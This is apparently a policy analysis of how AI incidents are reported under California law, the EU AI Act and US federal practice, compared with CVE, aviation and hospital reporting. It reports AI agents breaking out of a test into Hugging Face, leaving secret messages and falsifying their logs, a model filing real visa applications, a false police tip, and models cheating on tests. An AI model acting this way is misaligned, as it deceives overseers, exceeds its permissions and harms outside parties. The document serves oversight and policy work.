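- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest part to satisfy. The breach showed that the agents were capable, but so do most improvements in AI, and one break-in with limited damage is far from an event that kills 50 people.

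Later evidence strengthened the case that deception was involved. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the breach with OpenAI's permission and published its findings on 26 August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board they were using, and 700 joined the attack.

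Falsifying logs looks much more like deception than simply using every available route to finish a task does. It may also be relevant to the third part, since a developer that cannot trust its logs would find it harder to stop something worse. But whether that raises catastrophic risk "materially" is still a matter of judgement.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object to the order of events the definition assumes. A company has to know whether its model was deceptive and how much the risk has risen before it can tell whether it must report. Often nobody can answer those questions without an investigation, and one purpose of a report is to let the authorities decide whether one is needed.

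### Why California received no mandatory report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" of the law. The office's spokesperson later told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, so the evidence about the logs was not yet public.

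The office's reading of the law is reasonable, though not the only one. The definition is so demanding that OpenAI could have had good-faith doubts about every part of the fourth trigger. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

The state might have learned very little even from a mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena write that existing laws require little more than the date and a short summary. The office would not have learned how secure the test environment was, how quickly OpenAI noticed the breach, or whether there had been earlier warnings.

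Large frontier developers must also send California's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An analysis by the California Assembly puts the revenue threshold for a large developer at $500 million. These summaries could include an escape like this one, but a developer might leave it out if it did not consider the escape relevant to catastrophic risk, and a quarterly summary could arrive long after the event.

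California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need a report under SB 53 to act. He opened an investigation and issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Bonta sued OpenAI in November, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack. A state can therefore pursue a company over an event that its reporting law does not cover, but it first has to learn of the event some other way. In this case, Hugging Face and OpenAI had both made the hack public.

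State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. It would also have required annual outside audits, which SB 53 does not. Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing it. Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate AI instead.

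### What the European authorities could do

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but it is unclear whether the company had to. Fischer and Presta think the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the breach, since it caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. But the Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

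It is also unclear whether companies must report incidents involving models they have not released. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that this leaves room to dispute whether the reporting duty applies to a model still in internal testing. If that is right, a company might not have to report an unreleased model's escape, even if it did serious damage.

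OpenAI filed no formal report about a later security incident known as "RubyGems", according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI may have treated the two incidents differently because of that uncertainty, or because the huge publicity around Hugging Face would have made silence pointless.

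The AI Office could go further than California's emergency office. It gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, a few weeks after the breach. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to that summer's amendments, lists powers to request information, evaluate models, order remedies and impose fines. The office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that a violation continues.

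The office has started by sending OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Anthropic received a request because one of its own recent models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

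The first of those questions is telling, because if the reporting system worked well, the Commission would already have the number.

The AI Act also does not require an independent investigation after an incident, or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. Zaheed Kara points out both gaps in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. A rival company with the same weakness in its test environment might therefore learn nothing from OpenAI's notice to the AI Office.

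### The visa applications and the false police tip

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by models it had been testing. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The State Department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

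None of the laws in the table clearly covers this incident. The applications injured nobody, and nothing suggests that the model was deceiving Anthropic. The incident is still a useful warning, because a model that substitutes a live website for a broken practice page could do real damage if the site were used to move money or change a prescription.

Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months.

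A legal deadline might not have shortened that delay by much. The deadlines in California and the EU start when a company discovers an incident, and most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic had noticed the tip. Anthropic notified the police fairly soon after finding it. A rule that only sets a deadline after discovery gives companies no reason to monitor their tests more closely, and could even reward them for looking less carefully.

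Fischer and Presta describe two other delays. The table compares all three.

| Incident | Delay | What accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to the police | About two months until detection, then a week or two until notice | Mostly late detection |
| OpenAI's agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | A month between discovery and notice to the government | OpenAI waited to complete its own investigation, and later apologised for this |
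| Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an outside laboratory's test | Nearly two months before Google told the public | Google disclosed it only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment |

These cases are some of the best evidence on what delays the reporting of AI incidents, and confusion over terms is not given as a cause in any of the accounts. OpenAI could tell without a shared taxonomy that Australia's government would want to hear about a breach of its portal. When it did write, it used a general public inbox, so it may not have known whom to contact.

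Definitions could still have mattered indirectly. If the law had plainly covered the Medicare breach and set a 72-hour limit, OpenAI would have had to send a short first notice and add its findings later, instead of waiting a month.

### The US federal response

Fischer and Presta found at the end of November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report events like these. The White House has relied on agreements and public pressure instead. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits.

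After Anthropic's disclosures, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to alert federal officials. "Immediately" is stricter than any state deadline. But no clear law backs the demand, so it depends on companies' cooperation, and each company would still have to decide for itself what counts as an incident.

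The next day, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices that offer an answer. As Hoefer explains, the practices define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or safeguards its operator had set. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an outsider directed the agent, for example through a prompt injection. A control near miss is an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

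This definition depends on what the agent did, whereas the EU's depends on the harm that followed. The table applies the tests to five events. The last three events are invented, and most of the answers are interpretations.

| Event | EU: serious incident? | States: critical safety incident? | Federal practices: control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents under test break into Hugging Face | Disputed | No, according to California officials | Yes |
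| A model files 20 visa applications on a live site | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| An agent under test tries to reach the internet, and a safeguard stops it | No | Only if it deceived its developer and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | A near miss, if the risk was foreseeable |
| A criminal directs a model to attack a hospital, and one patient dies | Probably | Probably not | No, because an outsider directed it |
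| A suicidal user of a chatbot sees no crisis message and dies | Probably, if the missing message contributed | No | No |

The federal test is the broadest for agents that act on their own, but it would not cover the missing crisis message in ChatGPT Health, even if someone died. That limit makes sense in guidance about training and testing advanced agents, but it makes the number of control incidents a poor measure of how much harm AI does.

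Under the practices, companies should also preserve evidence, keep tamper-proof logs, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause, and then strengthen their controls before restarting the system. This connects reporting to repair more directly than a notice with a date and a summary does. Companies can voluntarily send the three agencies what they learn about incidents and near misses.

### The case for reporting near misses and internal tests

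The Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and the attacks by Gemini all happened during tests. Arnold and Llerena expect more events of this kind, because developers usually have models more powerful than any they sell. Developers use these models themselves first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A law that applies only once a product is on the market would not cover the most capable systems during that period.

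They propose that companies report whatever would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including surprising behaviour, dangerous skills in biology or cyberattacks, and security failures. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and that the company had paused some internal work (Fortune, 2026). Nothing had gone wrong, so no definition of an incident would cover the announcement. Yet the authorities probably learned more from it than they would from many minor incidents.

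Near misses are also useful because they are more common than harmful incidents. If one escape in a hundred causes damage, a law that requires reports only when there is harm will give the authorities one case to study instead of a hundred. Hoefer adds that a collection of reports could show which safeguards repeatedly stop an agent, and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm.

GovAI makes seven recommendations to lawmakers. The right-hand column matches each to something that happened in 2026.

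| Recommendation | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Include near misses in mandatory reporting | The EU's definition omits them, and the states' covers very few |
| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI decided what outside investigators could examine |
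| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's |
| Specify which data developers must keep | The agents had falsified parts of their own logs |
| Test "safe harbour" rules that encourage early and candid reports | Companies that disclose may face lawsuits |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | The EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely |

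Events most strongly support the third recommendation. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem. Their findings on the agents' behaviour were valuable, but the public still does not know whether OpenAI ignored earlier warnings.

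The seventh matters most for fixing hazards. None of the state laws' reporting triggers depends on whether a company has fixed anything, so a company could meet every reporting deadline and leave the hazard in place.

OpenAI has asked California to also require companies to report conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That wording would clearly include the Hugging Face breach, and the word "could" might also bring in some near misses. It would probably not include the visa applications or the police tip, because a public form and a tip line are open to anyone.

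### Burden, false alarms and lawsuits

The main practical objection to mandatory near-miss reporting is that the authorities could receive far more reports than they could read. METR has found that AI models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, and every attempt might count as a near miss.

Suppose ten developers each run a million agent tasks a month, and in one task in 10,000 the agent tries to get around a restriction. If the law required a report of every attempt, the authority would receive 1,000 a month. At two hours per report, it would need about 12 full-time staff just to read them. If the law covered only attempts that reached a system outside the company, and one in a hundred did, there would be ten reports a month. The authority could study those properly, but it would miss the 990 attempts that safeguards had stopped, including any that came close to succeeding.

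To address this, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report the most serious incidents at once and summarise the rest in periodic reports with anonymised details. An authority would then receive one table a month from each developer instead of 100 separate notices, and could ask for more information if the numbers suddenly rose. For the serious cases, a brief first notice would let engineers concentrate on stopping the damage. Wei and Heim, who studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, likewise discuss combining mandatory reporting above a threshold with voluntary channels.

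A developer with better monitoring will detect more attempts, so periodic totals may make it look more dangerous than a careless competitor that detects few. To compare developers, the authority would also need to know how many tasks each one ran and how it looked for problems.

Reports could also cause false alarms. An agent that tries a blocked web address may only be following a broken link. If a newspaper obtained a list of 1,000 "near misses", readers could not tell such errors from real attempts to escape. Keeping the reports confidential would reduce this problem but prevent outsiders from learning from them. Arnold and Llerena note that researchers, including employees of rival companies, asked many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face breach because they could discuss it in public. Publishing yearly totals and selected cases would be a reasonable compromise.

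Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Hoefer writes that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Other developers need these details to avoid the same failure, but someone suing the company would look for them too. Criminal charges are less of a threat because, according to Fischer and Presta, the main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts by itself.

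California's lawsuit may make other companies more cautious about volunteering details, though OpenAI could hardly have kept the breach secret after Hugging Face announced it. A company is more tempted to stay silent about events that nobody outside it has noticed, such as a model filing a practice form on the wrong website. Arnold and Llerena warn that a mostly voluntary system puts more scrutiny on companies that cooperate than on those that do not.

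A safe harbour is a rule that protects companies from some legal consequences if they report. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed one in 2024 in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. If reporting removed all liability, a company could harm someone and owe them no compensation as long as it filed a report. A narrower rule could stop people from using the report itself as evidence but let victims prove the facts in other ways. Companies would then risk much less by reporting candidly, but would still have a reason to be careful. GovAI's suggestion to test such rules first is sensible because nobody knows how much they would increase reporting.

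The objections to a duty to report every near miss separately and immediately are strong, but they apply much less to a duty to report promptly when an agent reaches an outside system without permission. Such events seem rare enough for an authority to handle, they are easier to recognise than "deception", and the affected organisation needs to know about them even if they cause no damage.

### Open models and deployed agents

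Better rules for frontier developers would still not cover many AI systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) criticises New York's RAISE Act for defining its scope by the computing power and money used to train a model. Those figures are a poor guide to what an agent built on the model can do, who is using it, or which accounts and tools it can reach.

Research from the University of Toronto in June 2026 showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. By early 2026, people had deployed hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

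Suppose a small accounting firm downloads an open model and builds an agent that sends invoices, and the agent emails every client's bank details to the wrong people. The model's developer cannot see this, because the model runs on the firm's own computers. The firm can see it, but state law would not require a report, because the firm did not train a frontier model and the leak would not meet the states' definition anyway. Data protection law might require the firm to report the leak, but that report might not mention the model, so other firms using it might get no warning.

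Matias and Zhang recommend judging an agent's risk by its independence, its setting and the tools it can use, and extending reporting to everyone who supplies or deploys it. This fits how hazards arise, since many exist only in one application of a model. But the wider reporting would add thousands of small companies to a system whose authorities still struggle to get complete answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The accounting firm probably could not explain why its agent failed, and might not know which version of the model it was running.

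A lighter duty would suit firms of that size. They could report only actual harm or unauthorised access, on a short form that names the model, while the largest developers would also have to report near misses and investigate causes. Matias and Zhang want cheaper ways to report, partly because they think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid it. They also argue that transparency rules will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analysing incidents. Without them, the accounting firm might call the leak an email error and another firm might call it an agent failure, and an official reading both reports might not realise that the same model was involved.

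## What shared vocabularies achieved in other fields, and whether they would help with AI

In the 1990s, people who ran computer networks often could not tell whether two warnings were about the same flaw. One well-known flaw was in phf, a small program that let visitors to a website search a phone book. The flaw let outsiders run commands on the website's computer. *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, by Martin, Christey and Baker, shows that in 1998 twelve organisations each had a different name for it. Cisco called it "HTTP–cgi-phf", and IBM called it "ERS-SVA-E01-1996:002.1".

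Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) reported that administrators could not apply a fix if this confusion left them unsure which problem it was for.

### A list with almost nothing in it

In *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (1999), Mann and Christey proposed the list that became CVE. They worked at MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government, and were trying to combine several security tools. When they looked up flaws in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, one tool had 13 tests, one database returned 20 results and another returned four, so they could not tell how many flaws there were.

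They proposed giving each vulnerability only a unique name and a short description. They doubted that security specialists could agree even on how to record which operating systems a flaw affected. Each company could keep its own categories and severity ratings and use the common name to link its records to everyone else's.

MITRE released the first 321 entries in September 1999, after agreeing on them with a board that included competing companies. Expanding the list took a lot of work. In summer 2000 ten organisations handed over their databases, which held about 8,400 entries. According to Martin and colleagues, MITRE dealt with them as follows:

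| Result by 2002 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Duplicates, or outside CVE's definition | 2,500 |
| Too vague or poorly referenced to use yet | 3,900 |
| Set aside for study, many of them insecure settings rather than software bugs | 1,100 |
| Turned into 563 proposed CVE numbers | 900 |

Meanwhile a backlog of newly discovered flaws built up, because in summer 2001 MITRE put more effort into the older ones.

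Once CVE numbers existed, an administrator could take one from a scanner's report and look up the repair in another company's database. Buyers could also compare scanners by which numbers each one detected. These gains are real, but they do not show how many days CVE saved. In The Daily Swig's *CVE board looks ahead to the next 20 years of vulnerability identification*, CVE board member Kent Landfield said that part of the original problem was operational, because a company with three or four security products would see a different name for the same threat in each.

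### Agreed numbers and disputed scores

People can use a shared ID number to confirm they are discussing the same flaw, but it doesn't show how serious the flaw is. CVSS, the standard severity score, is supposed to give the same result whoever does the scoring. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate common types of vulnerability. They split roughly 60 to 40 on whether an attack could spread beyond the faulty component, for each vulnerability where the study examined this question. Agreement on the question was close to zero, on a scale where 1 is full agreement.

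Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them changed their severity ratings. Years of experience made no difference, but people who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% had never read those documents. Most participants still found CVSS useful.

Organisations also score the same vulnerability differently. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the scores of numbering authorities with those of the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs. The scores differed for about 27,000 of the 44,000 vulnerabilities that both had rated. For 73% of the authorities, the rating of a typical vulnerability differed from the NVD's on at least one of CVSS's eight parts.

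Some of these differences are legitimate. A flaw may be harder to exploit in a product that ships with extra protection switched on, so the company that makes it can reasonably give the flaw a lower score. In other cases the public description was too short to support any particular score.

On a broader measure, the share of authorities that typically disagreed with the NVD fell from 48% to 16% after January 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better descriptions may explain the fall. However, the measure counts an authority and the NVD as agreeing when only the authority scored a vulnerability, so the share would also fall if the NVD scored fewer vulnerabilities.

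The NVD has struggled to keep up with submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. NIST (2026) therefore announced that from 15 April it would analyse priority vulnerabilities first and list the rest without scheduling them for analysis. This means a flaw can still wait months for analysis after it has been given an agreed number.

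CVE's dependence on its only sponsor, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, has also caused trouble. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reported that in April 2025 the agency extended MITRE's contract to run the programme only as it was expiring. A dispute followed over who should control the programme. By March 2026, CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract to remove the imminent expiry date, according to unnamed sources in CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026).

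### Aviation: a near miss that one airline kept to itself

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 struck a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach. The crew thought this meant they could descend at once, but the controller assumed they would stay high enough to clear the terrain. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines.

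The crash happened partly because pilots and controllers understood a standard phrase differently. But getting United's warning about the earlier near miss to TWA required a channel that pilots at every airline trusted, which an agreed category for the near miss would not have provided.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting system in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports. The FAA does not use the reports to penalise pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

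Pilots, controllers and others describe what happened in their own words, and specialists assign the categories afterwards, so a pilot does not need to know the taxonomy to file a report.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (a UN agency) and a US partnership of government and industry set up a team that maintains common categories for accidents and incidents, such as "loss of control in flight" and "runway excursion" (when an aircraft runs off the runway). If an engine fails and the pilot then loses control, investigators record both the engine failure and the loss of control, so they do not have to argue about which category is correct.

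Confidential reporting to NASA is voluntary, but international rules require countries to investigate accidents and serious incidents and to share data about them. Since 2015, European law has required pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report certain kinds of event within 72 hours, and it restricts how employers and authorities can use the reports against them.

The US partnership estimated that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83% in the decade to 2008. Shared categories probably contributed, because they helped analysts see which kinds of accident killed the most people. But airlines also installed better terrain warnings and changed their training, so the effect of the categories is unknown. NASA's reports also cannot show how common a hazard is, because nobody knows how many people choose not to report.

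### US hospitals: a common form without much data

The US hospital system is a less encouraging precedent. A 2005 federal law let hospitals send confidential reports to specialist patient safety organisations and protected those reports from use in lawsuits. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which does not regulate hospitals, then wrote the Common Formats, a set of standard definitions and questions. They cover incidents, near misses and "unsafe conditions", which closely match AI incidents, near misses and hazards. Hospitals do not have to take part.

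The law also called for a national database, whose first data came out in June 2019, 14 years after the law passed and about a decade after the first full version of the Common Formats.

In 2010, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked into the slow start. Few of the patient safety organisations it interviewed had begun to receive data. Some were still setting up, some were waiting for the agency to finish a standard way of collecting data, and some were still explaining the legal protections to hospitals. The missing standard was one of several causes.

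In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. But the requirement to use the Common Formats discouraged some of these organisations from contributing to the national database, so the inspector general recommended that the database accept other formats as well. Hospitals already had their own reporting software and categories, and converting their records took work that mostly benefited other people.

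The legal protection was also less certain than it looked. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the federal law did not shield records that the state's constitution entitled patients to see.

An earlier review by the inspector general, published in 2012, provides some of the best evidence that definitions matter. It found that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff had not considered about 62% of all harmful events reportable. They had failed to report another 25% that were of a kind they usually reported. A clear list of reportable events could plausibly have helped with the 62%, but not with the 25%.

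The inspector general found that 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered some harm in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. This shows that a common form achieves little just by existing, though it is not a fair test of the national database, which had not yet published anything.

### Which conditions exist for AI

| Condition | Software security | Aviation | US hospitals | AI in late 2026 |
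|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral custodian | MITRE, with a board that includes competing companies | NASA for confidential reports, an international team for categories | A research agency that does not regulate hospitals | None for hazards, several for incidents |
| Protection for people who report | CVE itself provides none | Strong for unintentional mistakes | Broad, but courts have disputed its limits | No general safe harbour |
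| Usable tools | Scanners look up the numbers automatically | People report in their own words | The forms fit poorly with existing software | FLARE-AI, which launched with few direct connections |
| Duty to take part | Mostly pressure from customers | Compulsory for serious events, voluntary for NASA's system | None | Compulsory only for a narrow set of events |

CVE spread without a general legal duty to use it because companies that sold security tools gained customers by supporting it. NIST had also recommended that federal agencies use compatible products. Aviation needed both protection for people who report and rules that require reporting, because a pilot gains little from admitting a mistake. AI developers similarly gain little from reporting problems with their own products, but they would benefit, as the tool makers did, when a shared identifier saved them from reading the same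 complaint repeatedly.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that encrypted web connections became the norm partly because free certificates made them easy to set up. But they doubt that AI safety will spread as easily. A website works just as well with encryption, but making a model safer may mean holding back some of its abilities, which companies may refuse to do.

### The case that vocabulary is the bottleneck

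As the phf flaw illustrates, people cannot fix a problem if they do not know which one a warning describes, however much money or goodwill they have. The hospital study adds that people may not report harm at all if they do not recognise it as reportable. Recognising harm is even harder with AI, since a chatbot's bad answer may look to a user like an ordinary mistake.

Longpre and colleagues describe AI researchers who approached them more than once with flaws that affected several developers. These researchers wanted to report the flaws responsibly but did not know where to send the reports.

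Confusion over terms may also make the other causes harder to address. A regulator cannot easily punish slow repairs without a definition of what needs repairing, and a company cannot work out how many staff it needs if it cannot tell 1,000 hazards from one hazard reported 1,000 times. On this view, companies neglect hazards partly because nobody can count them well enough to hold anyone responsible.

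However, the comparison with phf is weaker for hosted chatbots. In 1998, thousands of administrators each had to match a warning to a patch and install it, whereas OpenAI can fix ChatGPT Health once for all its users, who do not need to know what the company calls the fault. A common name matters much more when many organisations have to act, such as when hospitals run their own copies of an open model or when several developers' models share a weakness.

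### The case that the causes lie elsewhere

Hospitals had standard definitions for about a decade before the national database published anything. Software flaws have had common ID numbers since 1999, but NIST still cannot analyse every flaw. If the lack of a shared vocabulary were the main obstacle, both systems should have worked much better once they had one.

A company may also understand a hazard and still not fix it. A fix could delay a launch or make the model refuse more requests, customers may not notice the danger, and a written record could help someone sue. The best-documented delays of 2026 came mostly from late detection and from companies waiting to finish their own investigations, not from uncertainty about terms.

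Shared definitions also cannot remove disagreement about values. Experienced CVSS users still disagree on its questions, even though these are narrow and technical and the official documents cover many of them. There is no official answer to whether a joke about religion is harmful, so two reviewers could use the same definition of "hateful content" and still reach opposite verdicts.

Each explanation predicts delay at a different point and suggests a different test.

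| Explanation | Where the delay should occur | What should shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Choosing a recipient, matching duplicates, and passing a report between organisations | Clear definitions and common numbers, even if nothing else changes |
| Competition | After the developer has confirmed the hazard, especially if a repair would cost sales or delay a launch | Publicity, customer demands or penalties |
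| Fear of liability | Between a private repair and a public notice | Legal protection for reports |
| Lack of staff | In the queue, for embarrassing and harmless faults alike | More staff or fewer worthless reports |
| Disagreement about values | After the developer has reproduced the behaviour, while people argue about whether it is harmful | A decision by someone with authority, or different settings for different users |

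These causes overlap, so a clearer vocabulary could also shorten a queue. Suppose a report takes 60 days to produce a repair: six to reach the right recipient, nine to establish whether the fault is already known under another name, 30 in a queue, and 15 while managers and lawyers decide what to do. A perfect vocabulary could save at most the first 15 days. If common numbers also let staff discard 30% of the queue immediately, roughly the share that MITRE discarded in 2000, the wait might fall by another nine days. The repair would then take 36 days, and most of that time would be unrelated to vocabulary.

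These figures are invented, and nobody has published such a breakdown for AI hazards. Producing one would be fairly easy if developers recorded when each stage began and ended.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts problems into three kinds: those where experts lack scientific or technical consensus, those where AI practice clashes with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but fail to do it. Better vocabulary can help with the first kind, though experts may use the same word and still disagree about how to measure what it describes. It does not help with the last kind, such as when a developer ignores a clear report.

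Sidhpurwala and colleagues are therefore probably right that poor agreement causes some delay, but they overstate its effect. The delay is probably longest when a hazard affects many organisations and shortest when one company both owns the product and understands the fault.

### One standard, a common core or translation

Organisations can make their records compatible in three main ways. They can all adopt one taxonomy, share a few basic fields and add their own, or keep their own systems and maintain tables that translate between them.

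| Remedy | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One standard taxonomy | Counts are directly comparable | Many organisations must change their systems, and some will find that their own needs no longer fit |
| A common core with local extensions | People can link records without agreeing on everything | Details outside the core still cannot be compared |
| Translation tables | Nobody has to change existing records | Someone must maintain many tables, and some categories have no equivalent |

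The number of tables needed to translate directly between databases grows quickly. Mann and Christey calculated that n databases need n(n − 1)/2 tables. Twelve reporting systems would need 66, and if one system changed its categories, someone would have to revise 11 of them. If each system instead translated into a common list, 12 tables would be enough, and a change to one system's categories would affect only one table.

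However, translating through a common list loses some detail. Two databases might both separate missing crisis messages from wrong drug doses, but if the common list has only "health harm", the translated records lose that distinction. A table that maps one database's categories directly to the other's would keep it.

Some categories also overlap without matching. Mann and Christey suggested recording whether one entry equals another, includes it or only intersects with it. A program can safely chain the first two relations. If "unsafe medical advice" includes "wrong drug dose", and "wrong drug dose" includes "wrong dose for a child", then "unsafe medical advice" also includes "wrong dose for a child". Chaining intersections, however, would produce false links. "Unsafe medical advice" overlaps with "misinformation", which overlaps with "election interference", but almost no medical advice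 is election interference.

A common core of fields seems the best choice for AI. It could consist of an identifier, a plain description, the system and version, the date, and whether harm has occurred. A hospital could then add clinical categories, and a security team could add methods of attack. Translation tables would still help with old records and with a few pairs of databases that need to exchange more detail.

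Sidhpurwala and colleagues similarly propose a community taxonomy that is openly licensed and developed in public. Each model maker could add variations as long as it kept the core elements. The OECD's definitions of incident and hazard, which two researchers from the Digital Safety Research Institute helped draft, likewise leave the scope to each country.

A core would be less useful for comparing severity or counting types of harm across countries. A single standard with worked examples would be better for that, though experience with CVSS suggests that trained people would still disagree fairly often. A regulator could require that standard only for the few serious events that companies must report by law.

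### Formal standards and the danger of settling too early

The main formal standards define general terms and management processes, but none of them is a taxonomy of AI incidents. ISO/IEC 22989, from the two main international standards bodies, defines AI terms, and ISO 31073 does the same for risk management. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the AI risk standards ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 mainly address narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task, and were largely written before general-purpose models appeared.

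In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that companies can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. One draft, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. It covers quality management, which under the Act must include procedures for reporting serious incidents. Such a standard can require a company to have a reporting procedure without giving outside researchers a way to classify hazards.

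Mann and Christey argue that waiting for a complete taxonomy would be a mistake. They compare vulnerabilities to chemical elements. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier and colleagues listed 33 elements in the 1780s, more than 80 years before Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements in the periodic table. The list included light and heat, which are not elements, but it still gave chemists common names.

Settling categories too early is risky, particularly once laws and software depend on them, because they become hard to change. Version 4 of CVSS split "attack complexity" into two questions because the old one was ambiguous, but users can be slow to adopt such corrections. In a survey by Wunder and colleagues, 38% of users still worked with version 3.0 and 13% with version 2, although version 3.1 was available. An AI standard that defined a "harmful answer" in terms of chatbots would be similarly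 hard to update for agents that send emails and move money.

CVE reduced this risk by keeping classification out of its names, and by keeping a record of withdrawn numbers so that anyone using an old one could find out what had happened to it. An AI register could do the same. If investigators later found that two missing-banner reports had different causes, the register could split the entry, give the second fault a new number and link to it from the old one. Hospitals that had already acted on the original number would know to check again.
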